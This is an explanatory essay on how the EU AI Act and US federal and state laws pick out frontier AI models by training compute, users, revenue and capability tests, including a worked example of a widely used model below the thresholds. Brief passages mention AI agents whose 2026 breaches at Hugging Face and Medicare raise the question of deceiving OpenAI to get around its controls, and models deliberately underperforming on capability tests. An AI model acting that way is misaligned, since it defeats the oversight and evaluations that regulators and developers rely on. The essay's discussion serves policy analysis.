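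Passing 10,000 business users has a weaker effect than passing 10^25 FLOP. It satisfies only one of the criteria the Commission weighs, and the developer has no duty to report it. A widely used model below the compute threshold therefore stays outside the category unless it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission decides to include it, perhaps after an alert from its scientific panel.

Röttger and colleagues, who wrote their study for the Commission's research centre but do not speak for the Commission, explain why reach could matter on its own. A chat assistant with a slight political bias might shift each user's views a little. This would hardly affect society if the assistant had a thousand users, but it could if it had many millions, even if the model were far from the frontier. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, though they expect them to be less severe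 than those from dangerous capabilities. They propose that larger providers report their user numbers every month.

### From one federal order to three state laws

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first working compute threshold. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected its weights, and share the results of safety tests. According to Heim and Koessler, no company had officially reported a model that large as of July 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

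California's first attempt, SB 1047, also failed. The final version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and questioned whether computations and cost were the right basis for regulation.

A year later, California nevertheless enacted SB 53, which uses the same compute figure. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that figure includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model above that threshold and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the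 year before, the developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

New York and Illinois have similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as combining the 10^26 threshold with heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York's law requires more than $100 million in compute costs. Illinois goes further on enforcement and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

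| Law | Training compute | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | The Commission can add models, partly by number of users | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | A separate threshold for computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Enacted in September 2025 |
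| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | As in California, plus compute costs over $100 million according to Skadden | Enacted and since amended |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | As in California | Signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These laws also affect developers outside the three states, because they apply to anyone whose models users in those states can access. But the 10^26 FLOP threshold leaves out many strong models. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as outsiders commonly estimate, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which used less than three times as much, were below the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

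California uses compute to decide which models its reporting duty covers, but the events a developer must report depend on the harm. These events, called critical safety incidents, include death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or its developer loses control of it. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches met neither description. They would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

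### Does any law count deployment compute?

Ansari compared the AI Act, the revoked order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found no mention of inference in any of them. California's definition also counts only the compute used for training and later changes to the model. So does the one in Illinois, as summarised in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

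Two rules come close to counting the compute used to run models for users. Under a recital in the AI Act, which guides how to read the law, training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating this data is inference, but it is done for training rather than for users. The American order also required companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed, and Heim and Koessler point out that such clusters can run models as well as train them. However, the requirement was based on the clusters' capacity, not how much they were used, and it ended with the order. Chinese scholars went further in a draft AI law of March 2024, which lists "scale of use" alongside compute and parameters as a possible sign that a model needs more oversight. The draft has no legal force.

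A compute threshold for deployment would be hard to apply. For training, Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Ansari notes that this is easier with a few customers running long training jobs than with many small requests, often sent by software. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy. Lawmakers who want to measure a system's reach have therefore turned to users and revenue, which companies often record anyway.

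### Why a crude measure can still be a useful filter

Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should trigger lighter duties. A rough measure can justify a duty to notify the government or test a model, but a costly or permanent restriction needs better evidence, such as the results of those tests. They propose using training compute to select which models to examine, then using the findings to decide which safeguards to require.

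Training compute suits the first of these purposes because developers can easily estimate it before a run and cloud companies can check it against their usage records. The threshold also exempts most small organisations, because at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

Other fields use similar filters. The United States Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

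California's law follows this approach fairly closely. Compute and revenue determine which companies must write a safety plan, but in the plan companies must define dangerous levels of capability and base safeguards on test results. The AI Act departs from this approach somewhat, because duties to reduce risks and protect the model apply as soon as a model is in the systemic-risk category. Heim and Koessler think the Act's codes of practice should vary these duties according to test results.

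The laws count training compute beyond pre-training, which seems wiser than Heim and Koessler's advice to count pre-training only. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the state thresholds, but pre-training alone is well below them. Grok 4's training compute was reportedly split about equally between the two.

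### Should a threshold rise or fall?

The compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so a threshold has to fall too to keep covering models with that capability. But a lower threshold covers more developers, including some that can't afford the paperwork. It also covers models that experience may have shown to be harmless, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

As chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continued, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $10 million in 2030. A fixed cost threshold would have the opposite effect and cover fewer developers. At 2024 prices, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but by 2030 it would pay for about 10^27. A law that required both 10^26 operations and $100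 million, as SB 1047 would have done, would by then apply only to runs of at least about 10^27 operations, ten times its compute threshold.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim and Koessler object that more efficient hardware changes who can afford a training run, but not what a model trained with a given number of operations can do. The threshold was still 10^25 operations in July 2026.

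Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute fits these criteria better than capability tests do. Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Based on Grok 4, the largest known run, that threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations.

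### Five measures compared

The table compares training compute with four alternatives. Heim and Koessler rated training compute, users and capability tests, but not deployment compute or revenue.

| Measure | What it tracks | When it is known | Who can check it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability, roughly, among models of a similar date | Before training, as an estimate | Cloud companies and inspectors | Efficient small models, and models that gain a lot from longer reasoning |
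| Deployment compute | The total work a model does | During use | The developer and its cloud companies | More users look the same as longer answers, and private copies go uncounted |
| Users | Reach, and harms that build up from many small effects | After release | The developer, and outsiders partly through surveys | Rare but severe misuse, harm before release, and downloaded copies |
| Revenue | Commercial success and ability to bear the cost of rules | After the financial year ends | Auditors and tax authorities | Free models, new companies, and income from unrelated products |
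| Tested capabilities | What a model can do | During or after training | Testers with access to the model | Abilities the tests miss, and deliberate underperformance |

Tested capabilities are the most closely related of the five to the risk of misuse, but the hardest to measure well. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, and that testers can rarely prove a model lacks an ability. They suggest combining training compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, and with the number of users to identify the most widely used ones.

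### A hundred million users, below the threshold

Suppose a company uses 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, and a hundred million people use it. As in the earlier examples, each user accounts for 10,000 tokens a day.

The model's training compute is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. If the company has trained no larger model, none of the three state laws applies to it, whatever its revenue, because the revenue test only adds duties for developers already above the compute threshold.

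The model uses about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day to serve its users, which takes about 2,900 chips at the speed assumed earlier. After 135 days, this adds up to 10^25 FLOP, equal to the EU's threshold for training compute. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 31,000 chips to serve the same people, so a threshold of 10,000 chips would cover it but not this model, even though both have the same reach.

If one in ten thousand of the model's users were a registered business in the EU, the model would pass the threshold of 10,000 such users, and the Commission could consider this when deciding whether to add the model to the systemic-risk category.

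The company's revenue could be above or below the $500 million threshold. It would earn $1.2 billion a year if 5% of users paid $20 a month, but it might earn almost nothing from the same number of users if it gave the model away.

If tests showed that the model matched the most advanced ones, the AI Act would put it in the systemic-risk category regardless of its training compute, and the company would have to notify the Commission. If the model performed only moderately well, it would pass tests for dangerous skills but could still spread the kinds of bias that Röttger and colleagues describe.

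EU law can therefore cover this model, though perhaps only if the Commission chooses to include it, while the state laws cannot. This is a real gap in the state laws' coverage of bias. It matters less for the catastrophic risks that California's law addresses, unless the model has dangerous skills that its low training compute does not reveal. In the law's opening findings, the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require further legislation.

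### Keep the threshold, add to it, or regulate the company

The Institute for Law & AI would keep compute thresholds as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", as long as the law provides a way to update them. It adds that courts could use compute even where no law sets a threshold, for instance as evidence that a developer could have foreseen the harm its model caused.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, argues that without a threshold, governments would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which many start-ups could not afford. This is somewhat overstated, because a government could first screen models with a few cheap benchmarks, though cheap tests are also the easiest for developers to game. The piece also assumes that the most advanced models are always those trained with the most compute, which GPT-5 has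 since made doubtful. As a remedy, it proposes covering models below the threshold if they are as capable as those above it. It calls this "a bit of a fudge", but the AI Act works in much the same way.

Hooker's broader index of risk, which includes compute, would need a weight for each part. Someone would have to decide, for example, how many users count as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Annex XIII leaves this weighting to the Commission's judgement. The Commission can therefore respond to a model nobody anticipated, but a developer can't know before training whether the extra duties will apply.

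Additional measures would also make the rules harder to avoid. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra inference. California's definition limits the use of fine-tuning because it includes the original training run in a fine-tuned model's compute total. No current threshold counts the inference a model uses to answer users, which is the weakness Ord identified.

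In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. The case for this has grown stronger, because OpenAI's breaches of 2026 came from weaknesses in how the company ran its internal tests. Rules for a whole company could also cover strong models that took little compute to train. California only encourages developers to report incidents with models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if the developer is one of the world's largest.

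The state laws already regulate companies in part, because they combine a compute test for the model with a revenue test for its developer. But revenue is a poor way to identify the companies that matter most. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no customers would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, and a large retailer that trained one harmless model with more than 10^26 operations would exceed it. Spending on AI research would be a better test because it includes the experiments and internal use that revenue can miss. It would still leave out small developers of specialised biological tools, so governments would still need rules based on what those tools can do.
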